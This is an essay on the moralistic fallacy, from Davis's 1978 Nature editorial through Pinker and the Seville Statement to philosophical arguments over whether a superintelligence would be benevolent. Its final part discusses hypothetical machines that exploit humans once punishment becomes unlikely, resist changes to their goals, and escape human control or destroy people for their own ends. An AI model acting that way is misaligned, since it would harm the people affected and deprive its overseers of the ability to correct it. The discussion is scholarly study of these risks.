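# The Moralistic Fallacy and the Claim That Advanced AI Must Be Benevolent

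## How Bernard Davis named the fallacy in 1978

The moralistic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that something is true because it ought to be true. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, named it in 1978 during a dispute over whether scientists should stay out of certain fields of research. Writers have since applied the term well beyond that dispute, including in debates about advanced artificial intelligence.

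The simplest version of the inference is that a superintelligence that harmed people would be terrible, so none will exist. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Hardly anyone would dispute the premise, and it is an excellent reason to work on preventing such a machine, but it is not evidence that anyone will do that work or that it will succeed. A more ambitious version concludes that any superintelligence will be benevolent, meaning motivated to do good to others. This is a strong claim about motives, because a machine could know what is good without wanting to bring it about. Benevolence is also different from safety for humans. A machine without goodwill might be harmless because it has no means of acting on the world, and a benevolent one might still do damage by mistake. Unlike the simplest version, some arguments for a benevolent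 superintelligence add a premise about how minds work, and these should be considered separately.

### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

Davis described the moralistic fallacy as "the mirror image" of the naturalistic fallacy, which he credited to both David Hume and G. E. Moore, though the two philosophers had made different points.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without warning, start telling the reader how things ought to be. Statements about what is never, on their own, imply a statement about what ought to be, and this is called the is–ought gap. For example, "this law makes people poorer" does not imply that Parliament ought to repeal it unless one adds that laws ought not to make people poorer, which already contains an "ought". Hume never called the move from "is" to "ought" a fallacy, as the historian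 of science Lorraine Daston points out in *The Naturalistic Fallacy Is Modern* (2014). He explained the gap by assigning matters of fact to reason, and virtue and vice to the passions, which perceive them much as the senses perceive colours or heat.

Moore coined the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a mistake about definition. He held that goodness is simple and unanalysable, so anyone who says that "good" just means "pleasant" has confused two notions, whatever they go on to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* lists hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham among those he accused of it. Moore objected equally to definitions in metaphysical terms, which have nothing to do with nature. Daston observes that Hume himself was guilty by Moore's standard, since he derived moral judgements from the passions.

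By the 1930s, philosophers regularly confused Moore's naturalistic fallacy with Hume's point about deriving "ought" from "is". William Frankena, who had studied with Moore, tried to separate them in 1939 and concluded that about all they shared was a conviction that ethical and non-ethical matters differ in kind. Julius Kovesi, in *Principia Ethica Re-examined*, later found "no excuse or justification" for the way Hume's followers had taken over Moore's book. This discussion did not reach the biologists. Davis followed the usage of colleagues such as the Harvard zoologist E. O. Wilson, who in *For Sociobiology* (1975) warned readers against the naturalistic fallacy and explained it as concluding "that what is, should be".

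The moralistic fallacy reverses the error Hume described but has no real counterpart in Moore. Hume described a step from "is" to "ought", and one can imagine taking that step backwards, from "ought" to "is". Moore's error was a false identity, such as treating "good" and "pleasant" as the same notion, and reversing the order of the terms leaves the error unchanged.

Edward C. Moore, a different philosopher, had already used the phrase in 1957 as the title of a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, "The Moralistic Fallacy", but with another meaning.

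### The editorial in *Nature*

Biologists in the late 1970s were getting used to the idea that outsiders might restrict their work. Molecular biology had developed in "an era of almost complete permissiveness", as David Baltimore put it in *Limiting science* (1978), and that era seemed to be ending. The literary critic George Steiner joined the argument with a Bronowski Memorial Lecture, *Has Truth a Future?* As Geoffrey Heptonstall paraphrases him in *George Steiner* (2017), Steiner warned that an obsessive pursuit of truth can become predatory, and that there are moral constraints on the pursuit of knowledge.

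The hardest case for Steiner, on Davis's account, was research on the heritability of intelligence, that is, on how far differences in ability between people go with differences in their genes. Steiner suggested that a demonstration of heritable differences between ethnic groups might be irreconcilable with human justice. (Heritability among individuals and genetic differences between groups are separate matters. A trait can be highly heritable within each of two groups while the gap between their averages comes entirely from their circumstances. Davis's editorial moves from one to the other without comment.)

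Accounts differ on whether Steiner wanted a ban. Davis reported that Steiner rejected one because it would not work. In *Ethics don't come into it*, the biologist Lewis Wolpert (1998) recalled Steiner suggesting that some areas were so socially sensitive that they should be prohibited. Davis's version is probably more reliable, since he wrote soon after the lecture and Wolpert wrote twenty years later. Steiner could also have thought that some truths would be ruinous but that nobody could prevent their discovery.

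Davis also reports that *Nature*'s editorial of 2 February 1978 went further than Steiner and concluded that society was groping for a code against dangerous knowledge, comparable to the codes that protect the subjects of medical experiments. Davis sent a letter of protest, which the journal invited him to expand into a guest editorial (Davis, 1986). The guest editorial, *The moralistic fallacy* (1978), appeared that March, and Davis later reprinted it in his collection *Storm Over Biology*.

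Davis first challenged the analogy with medical ethics. Medical ethics forbids dangerous acts, such as exposing a subject to pain, risk or loss of dignity. Geneticists already follow similar rules and may not mate humans at will or move identical twins into different homes, however much they might learn from it. But medicine does not forbid an investigator to seek knowledge merely because the prognosis may be painful to hear. A code against dangerous knowledge would therefore have no precedent in medicine.

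He then questioned whether "dangerous knowledge" is a distinct category. People have been able to use discoveries for good or harm since fire and cutting tools, and nobody can foresee where a result will prove useful. For example, he thought there were very good reasons to forbid the cloning of humans, but that banning all the cell biology that might bring it nearer would seriously impair cancer research. He favored assessing new technologies earlier and controlling them better.

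Davis also argued that people who see a clash between truth and justice treat justice as fixed, when ideas of justice keep adapting to what people learn. Darwin had destroyed the supernatural basis of a moral consensus, yet concern for human rights had since grown. Davis added that genetics had done more against racism than its critics allowed. Evolutionary theory showed that all races are related, and population genetics replaced racial "types" with overlapping distributions, so nobody can infer a person's capacities from their ethnic group.

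Davis asked how the reasons being given for closing a field of research differed from those of Pope Urban VIII, under whom the Inquisition tried Galileo, or of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who drove genetics out of Soviet biology. He argued that science discovers the realities of nature rather than creating them. If scientists are forbidden to look, the facts "will still be there" and will still determine whether society's predictions come true. He concluded that racial justice should rest on moral conviction, not on "vulnerable assumptions about questions of fact". If equal rights depend on abilities being equally distributed, new data could undermine them.

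Davis then gave the name "moralistic fallacy" to "blocking off an area of inquiry on moral grounds". He called it a fallacy because such blocking keeps our knowledge of the area fixed and so becomes, "in effect, an illogical effort to derive an 'is' from an 'ought'".

### Whether a ban derives an "is"

Taken literally, a ban on research asserts no fact. Someone who argues that nobody should look for a finding because it would do harm has moved from one "ought" to another, and the finding could still be true or false. By contrast, "this would be a terrible thing to be true, so it is false" draws a conclusion about the world. The words "in effect" suggest that Davis saw this difference, and his remark about fixing knowledge is meant to connect the two arguments. He seems to have thought that a society always acts on some picture of the facts. If a field is closed, schools and the law keep using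 the picture people had at the time, and it stays in use because of a moral objection when it should depend on evidence.

This is a good answer for some cases. If officials already assume that abilities have the same distribution in every group, and have based policies on that assumption, then a ban on the research protects a factual belief for moral reasons. Davis evidently had this case in mind, because he warned against suppressing behavioural genetics out of fear that its results "may contradict our assumptions". If people instead admit that they do not know, and base no policy on either answer, a ban preserves their ignorance. That may be harmful or foolish, but nobody has drawn a factual conclusion from a moral one.

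The definition is also too broad. Davis accepted the rule against separating twins for research, while granting that such experiments would be powerful. That rule keeps knowledge from advancing on moral grounds, yet he saw no fallacy in it. He could reply that it forbids only one method of studying the area, but this distinction makes little difference when no other method could settle the question.

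Six years earlier, a contributor to The Spectator had better identified the error as the assumption that moral equality "necessarily presupposes equality of talents". People who assume this and rightly oppose discrimination have to insist that talents are equal, which makes them hostile to research. On this account, they derive an "is" from an "ought" when they form the belief, and the ban on research comes later to protect it. Davis's label soon shifted toward this meaning. The geneticist James Crow, reviewing the 1986 collection in *Altering the Public Image of Science*, summed up the fallacy as the effort to derive an "is" from an "ought", leaving out the blocking of inquiry.

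### What the critics feared

Davis was arguing with critics of Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975), which extended evolutionary explanations of social behaviour to humans. In an open letter quoted in Quillette's *Is Sociogenomics Racist?* (2018), a group of them wrote that theories of this kind had provided "an important basis" for American sterilisation and immigration laws between 1910 and 1930, and for the eugenics policies that led to the gas chambers. They also said such work excuses a society's institutions from blame for its social problems. In a talk of February 1976, *Evolution, Human Diversity, and Social Policy*, Davis called their suspicion of such work understandable and agreed that Social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary language to justify harsh social policy, had contributed to the background of the Nazi genocide. But he thought Social Darwinism was no better a model for modern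 human genetics than bloodletting is for modern medicine.

Most of Wilson's critics denied wanting any political limits on inquiry. They argued that claims need stronger evidence when a mistake would have grave consequences. The philosopher Philip Kitcher reports this reply in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and then develops a bolder one. The bolder reply answers Wilson's defence of free inquiry, but nearly all of it is also relevant to Davis.

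Kitcher imagines a society in which one group is worse off than the rest, partly because people used to think its members naturally unsuited to certain positions. The belief has disappeared from public discourse, but traces of it survive. Scientists then investigate whether it was true. If the public takes the results to support the belief, aid programmes end and the group's members lose self-respect, but if the public takes them to refute it, little improves. Kitcher also supposes that the evidence is likely to be indecisive, so a careful judge would put the probability that the belief is true at around 0.5, while the biased public would treat the same evidence as close to proof.

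Let *p* be the chance that the public reads the research as confirming the old belief, *h* the harm to the group if it does, and *g* the gain to the group if it does not. The expected effect on the group is (1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*. On Kitcher's political premise, *g* is near zero, and on his premise about bias, *p* is large, so the expected effect is negative. If people should not undertake projects that can be expected to make those who are already badly off worse off, they should not do this research.

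Kitcher does not argue from "ought" to "is". He never infers that the groups are equal in ability, and one of his premises is that the evidence would leave the matter undecided. A behavioural geneticist writing in Cato Unbound's *Race and IQ* (2007) also separates the moral question from the factual one, using the deliberately offensive example of a research programme on whether Jews have a genetic tendency to care about money. He grants that the trait would turn out heritable and that a small difference in scores would not surprise him, but he finds the project distasteful regardless of the result.

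Kitcher also replies to the comparison with Galileo. He argues that Galileo and Darwin opposed what nearly everyone around them believed, and that their societies were biased against their views. A scientist who now announces innate racial differences opposes official and academic opinion, but many people outside the universities, some of them powerful, are already inclined to agree. Kitcher sees this bias in the historical record too. From the skull-measurers of the nineteenth century onwards, one claim of natural inequality after another won wide acceptance until painstaking work showed that it lacked support.

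On the practical question, he ends up close to Davis. He thinks a ban would do more harm than the research, because people would conclude that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and he doubts that withdrawing public funds would go any better. He defends a moral reason for scientists to refrain from the research, but does not expect it to persuade the scientists concerned.

The remaining disagreement is largely factual. If people did base equality on moral conviction, as Davis urged, an unwelcome finding about averages would not lower anyone's standing, and *h* would be small. Kitcher's argument depends on people behaving otherwise, and he concedes that his case for this is only prima facie and that establishing it would take detailed sociological work. Davis told his readers how they ought to ground their commitment to justice but offered little evidence that they would do so.

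## How the meaning widened, and when an "ought" can support an "is"

Unlike Davis, most later writers use "moralistic fallacy" for a mistake in reasoning that anyone can make. The best-known version comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In an interview with the news agency UPI (2002) about his book *The Blank Slate*, he described the naturalistic fallacy as the idea that whatever occurs in nature is good, and the moralistic fallacy as the idea that "what is good is found in nature". His examples included narrators of wildlife documentaries who say that lions kill the weak and sick out of mercy, or that mice feel no pain when cats eat them. He also gave the belief that humans cannot have desires to kill, rape, lie or steal, because that would be too depressing. Davis's definition would not cover the narrators, because they are not blocking research.

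Pinker's formula does not quite fit his own examples. The formula is about good things being present in nature, but a viewer who thinks that mice cannot suffer, because their suffering would be horrible, has concluded that something bad is absent. The claim that nothing bad occurs in nature follows directly from "everything in nature is good", which is Pinker's naturalistic fallacy. Two people who share this false premise can therefore make opposite mistakes. On learning that some animals kill their young, one decides that infanticide must be acceptable, while the other, sure that infanticide is wrong, decides that it cannot really be natural.

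### The Seville Statement on Violence

This overlap probably explains why Pinker first attacked moralistic reasoning under the name "naturalistic fallacy". In *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, Pinker (1999) called *The Seville Statement* of 1986 a textbook example of that fallacy. As he reconstructs the argument, its signatories assumed that an innate tendency to violence would make violence justifiable, or at least make reform hopeless. Since violence is wrong and reform is desirable, they concluded that humans have no such tendency.

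The Statement grew out of the work of David Adams, who studied the brain mechanisms of aggression. He told the magazine Sapiens that the media treated his results as if he had "found the basis for war". He helped bring some twenty scholars to Seville in May 1986. One of them, Ramirez, recalls in *Biology Does Not Condemn Humanity to Violence* (2013) that UNESCO and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences each encouraged an earlier version of the project and then backed out, with UNESCO saying the topic was too "touchy". UNESCO endorsed the finished text in 1989.

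The signatories listed five claims and declared each one "scientifically incorrect":

- that humans have inherited a tendency to make war from their animal ancestors
- that war or any other violent behaviour is genetically programmed into human nature
- that human evolution selected for aggressive behaviour more than for other kinds
- that humans have a "violent brain"
- that war is caused by instinct or any single motivation

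The signatories did offer evidence. Some cultures have gone centuries without a war, which would be surprising if biology made war unavoidable. Breeders can quickly produce hyperaggressive animals by selecting for aggression, so natural conditions cannot have already maximized it. The signatories concluded that "biology does not condemn humanity to war".

Defenders read the whole text in light of that conclusion. Ramirez writes that humans may well have a propensity for aggressiveness, but that this does not make aggression or war inevitable. UNESCO's *What Is the Seville Statement on Violence* likewise says the message is that biology does not make it impossible to abolish war. Pinker agrees with this much. In the same lecture, he argued that war is not inevitable and pointed out that modern Britons are twenty times less likely to be murdered than their medieval ancestors.

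Some of the Statement's wording is much stronger, though. The signatories wrote that "violence is neither in our evolutionary legacy nor in our genes", which denies the propensity that Ramirez is willing to accept. Pinker challenged this stronger claim by citing lethal attacks among chimpanzees and reports that in some preagricultural peoples a third of the men are killed by other men. In *Is War in Our Nature?* (2019), the military historian Azar Gat similarly accepts the Statement's claim that war is not inescapable but rejects its claim that war is merely a cultural artefact. He argues that people have evolved capacities for violent conflict, peaceful competition and cooperation, and use whichever seems likely to serve them best.

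The Statement claimed too much, but it is harder to show that a moralistic fallacy was the reason. The signatories openly hoped to reduce pessimism during the International Year of Peace, but people who want a conclusion to be true can still have good evidence for it. They complained that others had used biology to justify war, but they never wrote that violence would be justified if it were innate. Pinker's diagnosis is a plausible guess about why careful scientists signed such a sweeping sentence, and I do not think the text alone can settle whether he is right.

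By 2016 Pinker was using the newer name. The science journalist John Horgan had written that he hated the theory that war has deep evolutionary roots, both because he thought it wrong and because it "encourages fatalism toward war". In *Steve Pinker demolishes John Horgan's view of war* (2016), a reply on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker accused Horgan and two anthropologists, Brian Ferguson and Douglas Fry, of the moralistic fallacy. His more useful objection was to the factual premise that the theory encourages fatalism. Disease and illiteracy also have deep roots in prehistory, and people have greatly reduced both, so accepting the theory gives nobody a reason to give up on peace. Horgan had also offered archaeological evidence, which has to be judged separately from his feelings about the theory.

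Critics have turned the charge against Pinker himself. He holds that evolution gave people sympathy and foresight as well as greed and malice, and that these faculties can restrain one another. *Blank Slates and Straw Dogs* (2013) finds this hard to distinguish from the moralistic fallacy, because his view roots values in nature. The objection seems mistaken, because Pinker's account of where sympathy comes from is a factual claim, and he does not infer that sympathy exists from the premise that it would be good.

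### Emotions that are wrong to feel

Philosophers of emotion use the term in a separate sense, which comes from a 2000 paper by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish two senses in which an emotion can be "appropriate": it can be morally right to feel, or it can fit, meaning that it represents its object accurately. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having something good that the envious person lacks. If the rival does have it, the envy fits, even if a decent person would not feel it. The moralistic fallacy, in their sense, is to conclude that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it, as when someone argues that a joke is not funny because it is cruel.

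As the philosopher Yao explains the warning, anyone who infers that an emotion is accurate or inaccurate directly from whether it is morally right to feel it deserves suspicion. This still allows moral considerations to bear on accuracy. Guilt presents one's own act as wrong, so whether guilt fits depends partly on whether the act was wrong. D'Arms and Jacobson want to keep that question separate from whether feeling the guilt would itself be right.

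In both their fallacy and Pinker's, a moral objection replaces inquiry into what something is like. But "this is enviable" and "this is funny" are evaluations, so their fallacy is not simply a step from values to facts. The rest of this discussion concerns factual conclusions.

### Three arguments with the same label

The simplest form of the argument is "it ought to be so, so it is". For example, someone might argue that courts ought to convict only guilty people, so everyone in this prison is guilty. The premise sets a standard for courts but doesn't show whether they meet it. Everyone in the prison may in fact be guilty, but we would have to look at their cases to find out.

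A second argument is "if it were true, the results would be bad, so it is false". For example, someone might argue that if the dam above a town is cracked, the town will flood, so the dam is not cracked. The premise describes a real causal connection, since a crack would cause a flood, but how much the town would lose has no effect on whether the dam is cracked. The dam may be sound, and the possible flood is a reason to send an engineer to check.

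The third is "believing it would do harm, so it is false". An example is the argument that a bank must be solvent because depositors would rush to withdraw their money if they thought it was insolvent. That belief would do the same harm whether it was true or false, so the harm is not evidence that the bank is solvent. The bank may well be solvent, but establishing that requires checking its accounts.

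Adams's defence of the Seville Statement shows how easy it is to make this last argument by accident. Adams (2005), in *Seville Statement on Violence*, reports research in which students who thought war intrinsic to human nature were less likely to take any action for peace. If that is right, it is a good reason to care what students believe and to correct them if they are wrong. It has no bearing on whether they are wrong, and Adams does not claim that it does; he appeals to the science for that. But *Why a Statement*, part of the brochure he wrote for UNESCO, treats the claim that war is "intrinsic to human nature and therefore inevitable" as a single "myth". The evidence against inevitability is strong, and a reader could easily think that it also counts against any innate tendency.

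Pinker replied that people who prefer an uplifting view of human nature are "surely better off with the truth". That is another empirical claim, and he did not need it, because a false belief would still be false even if it made everyone happier.

A welcome conclusion can have good support. In his 1999 lecture, Pinker argued that people of all races probably share the same basic mental faculties, and said his reason was not that this would be nice. He relied on claims about causes that a biologist could test: natural selection and sexual reproduction tend to make the members of a species alike, and human populations have kept interbreeding.

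### "Ought implies can"

An argument from an "ought" to an "is" needs a bridge premise, an added premise that makes the step legitimate. The most familiar is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. If a doctor ought to treat a patient, it follows that she can treat him, but not that she has done so or will.

Even the inference from "ought" to "can" is of limited use, because people usually apply the principle in the other direction. If they learn that the doctor has no drug that works, they conclude that she has no duty to cure the patient. Someone who argues that developers can build a benevolent superintelligence because they ought to faces the same difficulty. Anyone who doubts that developers can do this will also doubt that they have a duty to do it, and will say instead that they ought to try, or ought not to build a superintelligence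 at all.

Immanuel Kant built his moral argument for God on the principle that whatever morality commands must be possible. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he held that morality commands people to promote the highest good, a state in which people are virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue. Human beings cannot make happiness follow virtue, and nothing in nature guarantees it, so he argued that the highest good is possible only if there is a God who can bring the two together. A person who accepts the command therefore has to assume that God exists.

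The argument depends mostly on two premises, that morality really commands us to achieve the highest good and that only God could make this possible. This makes it more careful than "it would be good if God existed, so God exists". The usual objection is to the first premise. A doctor can have a duty to fight a disease that nobody will ever eradicate, and people might likewise have a duty to work toward the highest good without any guarantee that it can be reached.

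Kant also offered the moral argument as grounds for practical faith, not knowledge, having already argued that theoretical reason can neither prove nor disprove God's existence. A belief in benevolent machines is harder to defend this way, because engineers can gather evidence about it by testing machines and studying how training shapes them, whereas Kant thought no evidence could settle whether God exists.

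### How high stakes change the evidence required

Moral considerations can properly affect how much evidence a person demands before accepting a claim. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In a classic statement of it in 1953, Richard Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. No test makes either claim certain, but a sensible inspector will want far more evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill people.

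The stakes affect how probable a claim must be before accepting it is better than rejecting it. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *a* the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *r* the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting has an expected loss of *pr*, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *r*). This threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.99 if wrongly accepting the claim is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

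Suppose tests make it 95% likely that a drug is safe. An inspector who requires 99% should refuse to release it but still believe that it is probably safe. It would be a fallacy to infer that the drug is poisonous from how harmful a mistake would be. When Wilson's critics asked for stronger evidence, they were reasoning legitimately, as the inspector does in withholding the drug.

### When people act on an "ought"

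An "ought" can also help to cause a fact. Engineers decide that a bridge ought to carry forty-tonne lorries, they design it to do so, and it does. Someone who knows only that competent engineers set this requirement has good reason to expect the bridge to hold. That expectation depends on the engineers having accepted the requirement, acted on it and known how to meet it. A requirement that nobody accepts, or that nobody knows how to meet, gives no reason to expect the result.

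The same reasoning applies to a benevolent AI. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that developers try to build one, a 0.7 chance that their method works if they try, and a 0.8 chance that the result lasts if the method works. The chance of a lasting benevolent AI by this route is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, or about even.

The first number may be so high because a benevolent AI would be a very good thing. If this persuaded every developer to try to build one, that number would rise to 1 and the total to 0.56, but further agreement about the goal couldn't raise the total any higher. If the method had only a 0.1 chance of working, the total would be at most 0.08, however much everyone wanted it to succeed. Developers who care more might pay for more research and find a better method, but the estimate should then rise because of the research findings.

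## Arguments that a superintelligence would be good

Since 2008, several writers have argued that a very intelligent machine would tend to be good, or at least that people need not fear it. Most of them base this on a claim about how minds, societies or engineers work. Such a claim is a bridge premise, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that the premise is false or too weak. A few writers come closer to arguing that the alternative would be too unwelcome to be true.

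### Cooperation as the best policy

In 2008, the AI researcher Mark Waser responded to Stephen Omohundro's prediction that AIs would pursue resources much as human sociopaths do unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. Waser argued that any machine with enough foresight would realise that disregarding others works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches", as he later put it in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014). He offered humans as proof that intelligent beings learn this. His argument depends on the premise that cooperation serves almost any goal in the long run.

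In *Ethics as an Attractor*, another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel (2008), thought this might hold only among agents of roughly equal ability. An underclass can revolt because its members are about as capable as their rulers. If one group were vastly more capable, Goertzel expected members of each group to treat one another ethically, but the stronger group to exploit the weaker. Waser replied in the comments that slavery ended because it was economically worse than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been much less capable than their owners, so slavery was a poor test of his case.

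In a simplified calculation, let *c* be what a machine gains by cooperating with people, *e* what it gains by exploiting them, *q* the chance that people manage to punish exploitation, and *L* the machine's loss if they do. The machine does better by exploiting people when *e* − *qL* is greater than *c*. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman objected that a machine might be too powerful for humans to threaten, which would make *q* nearly zero. It would then do better by cooperating only if it gained more from working with people than from taking what they have (*c* > *e*).

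Waser replied that it would, eventually, because many diverse minds do better than a single immense one. But he conceded that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem", and he recommended giving machines moral emotions that they cannot modify. In the meantime, then, people's safety depends on the designers. Waser's argument also doesn't show that the machine would be benevolent, since a machine that helps people only because it benefits from doing so has no reason to continue once the benefit ends.

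Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence could lead to benevolence. A machine might have direct instrumental reasons to treat people well, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for them.

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) summarised a talk in which Fox gave some of the reasons. Rewards and punishments work only if someone can deliver them. A machine with a simple goal could use up things that humans need, and most complex goals require arrangements of matter in which humans could not survive. Cannon agreed that nobody should rely on benevolence emerging by itself, but doubted some of the steps. He asked whether a machine could be superintelligent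 if it set out to make money and destroyed the conditions for making money. It probably could not, but this gives a superintelligence reason to preserve only what its goal requires. For example, a machine whose goal is to win at chess may need an opponent, but not necessarily a human one.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing view its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to make as many paperclips as possible.

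Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent. More importantly, his thesis is about which minds are possible. If it is true, then "every superintelligence must be benevolent" is false, but most superintelligences that people actually build could still be benevolent. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis and begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

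Bostrom adds that agents usually have a reason to keep their goals. If a machine wants paperclips and can foresee that it would make fewer of them after losing interest, it has a reason to prevent the change. J. Dmitri Gallow tested claims of this kind with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and found a bias towards preserving one's desires, even when those desires are chosen at random. Bostrom notes exceptions here too. An agent might adopt a lasting goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. This could produce something like the lasting disposition Fox and Shulman describe, but only if the others have something to offer.

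### Feeling what others feel

The philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, accepts that a machine without consciousness could be indifferent to everyone. It might fill the universe with bliss or misery without knowing that the difference mattered. But he argues that a "full-spectrum superintelligence", which would also understand what experiences are like for those who have them, could not wantonly hurt anyone because it would feel their pain as its own. He compares this understanding to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel sensations that they see others undergo.

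Pearce's bridge premise is that fully understanding a pain includes being moved to prevent it. Gordon Worley, commenting on the piece, objected that humans feel empathy because they model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might not work this way. Another commenter replied that an AI without feelings could take over the world but would lack full-spectrum understanding. This reply saves the argument by defining full-spectrum understanding to include empathy. Pearce's argument still doesn't establish whether developers will build a full-spectrum mind before some other powerful machine. The premise also has a gap, since a mind that feels someone's pain could end the feeling by blocking the signal instead of preventing the pain.

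Pearce does not promise that humans would like the result. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living in their present form, and suggests that it might remake a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

### Learning a complicated goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Steve Petersen starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what a paperclip is. Programmers would have to specify whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. They cannot settle every such question in advance, so Petersen argues that a machine with any but the simplest goal must learn what its goal is.

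Learning needs a standard of success, but if a machine revises its final goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning that the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

Petersen then argues that coherence extends beyond a single self. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self. A coherent agent would plan in cooperation with its later selves. But software can be copied and altered freely, so there is no sharp line between a machine's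 later selves and its descendants, or between its earlier selves and its designers. There is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other humans. Petersen concludes that the machine would have to reconcile everyone's goals, and that doing this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from learning other people's goals to sharing them looks weakest. A historian can work out what a crusader wanted without wanting it too. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering, which Gibbard used against the view that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Petersen hopes to avoid the problem by adding beliefs about personal identity. But this Caligula could agree that there is no deep distinction between himself and other people and conclude that he should suffer as well.

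Petersen says that a superintelligence with a simple, precisely specified goal would leave humanity "in serious trouble", and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument has six steps. If the steps were independent and each had an 82% chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false.

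### Moral truths that motivate

A more traditional argument combines moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, with moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily gives one some motivation to do it. If a superintelligence could discover the moral truths, its moral judgements would follow them and move it to act. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the required combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, and remarks that a world would be "beautifully benign" if its laws of nature guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive for the good.

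Philosophers take the argument's premises seriously. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller.

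Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can defeat the motivation. A superintelligence might be neither normal nor rational in the relevant sense, or it might have a slight moral motivation and a much stronger desire for paperclips.

Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument but finds that the conclusion still does not follow. He considers amoralists, people who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feel no inclination to act on it. Strong internalists accept that someone could behave like this but deny that such a person is making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would say that it had not sincerely judged killing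 to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A defender could insist that a true superintelligence would also surpass humans at genuine moral judgement, including the motivation to act on it. But this makes moral motivation part of the definition of superintelligence, which is the same move that rescued Pearce's argument. A machine without that motivation would no longer qualify as a superintelligence, but it would be just as good at making paperclips.

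The Tall Order would not guarantee human survival either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and using the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

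### Reflecting on one's goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, without claiming that AI will be good. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like that of humans, only greater. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Humans can also reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with more general intelligence than any human should be able to do so too.

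Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go-playing program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Yet they apparently suppose that it could not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

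Häggström replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts. He asks what would happen if a paperclip maximiser wondered whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Since it still wants paperclips, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Usually it would keep its current goal. It might switch to conservation for the sake of paperclips if a stronger AI promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

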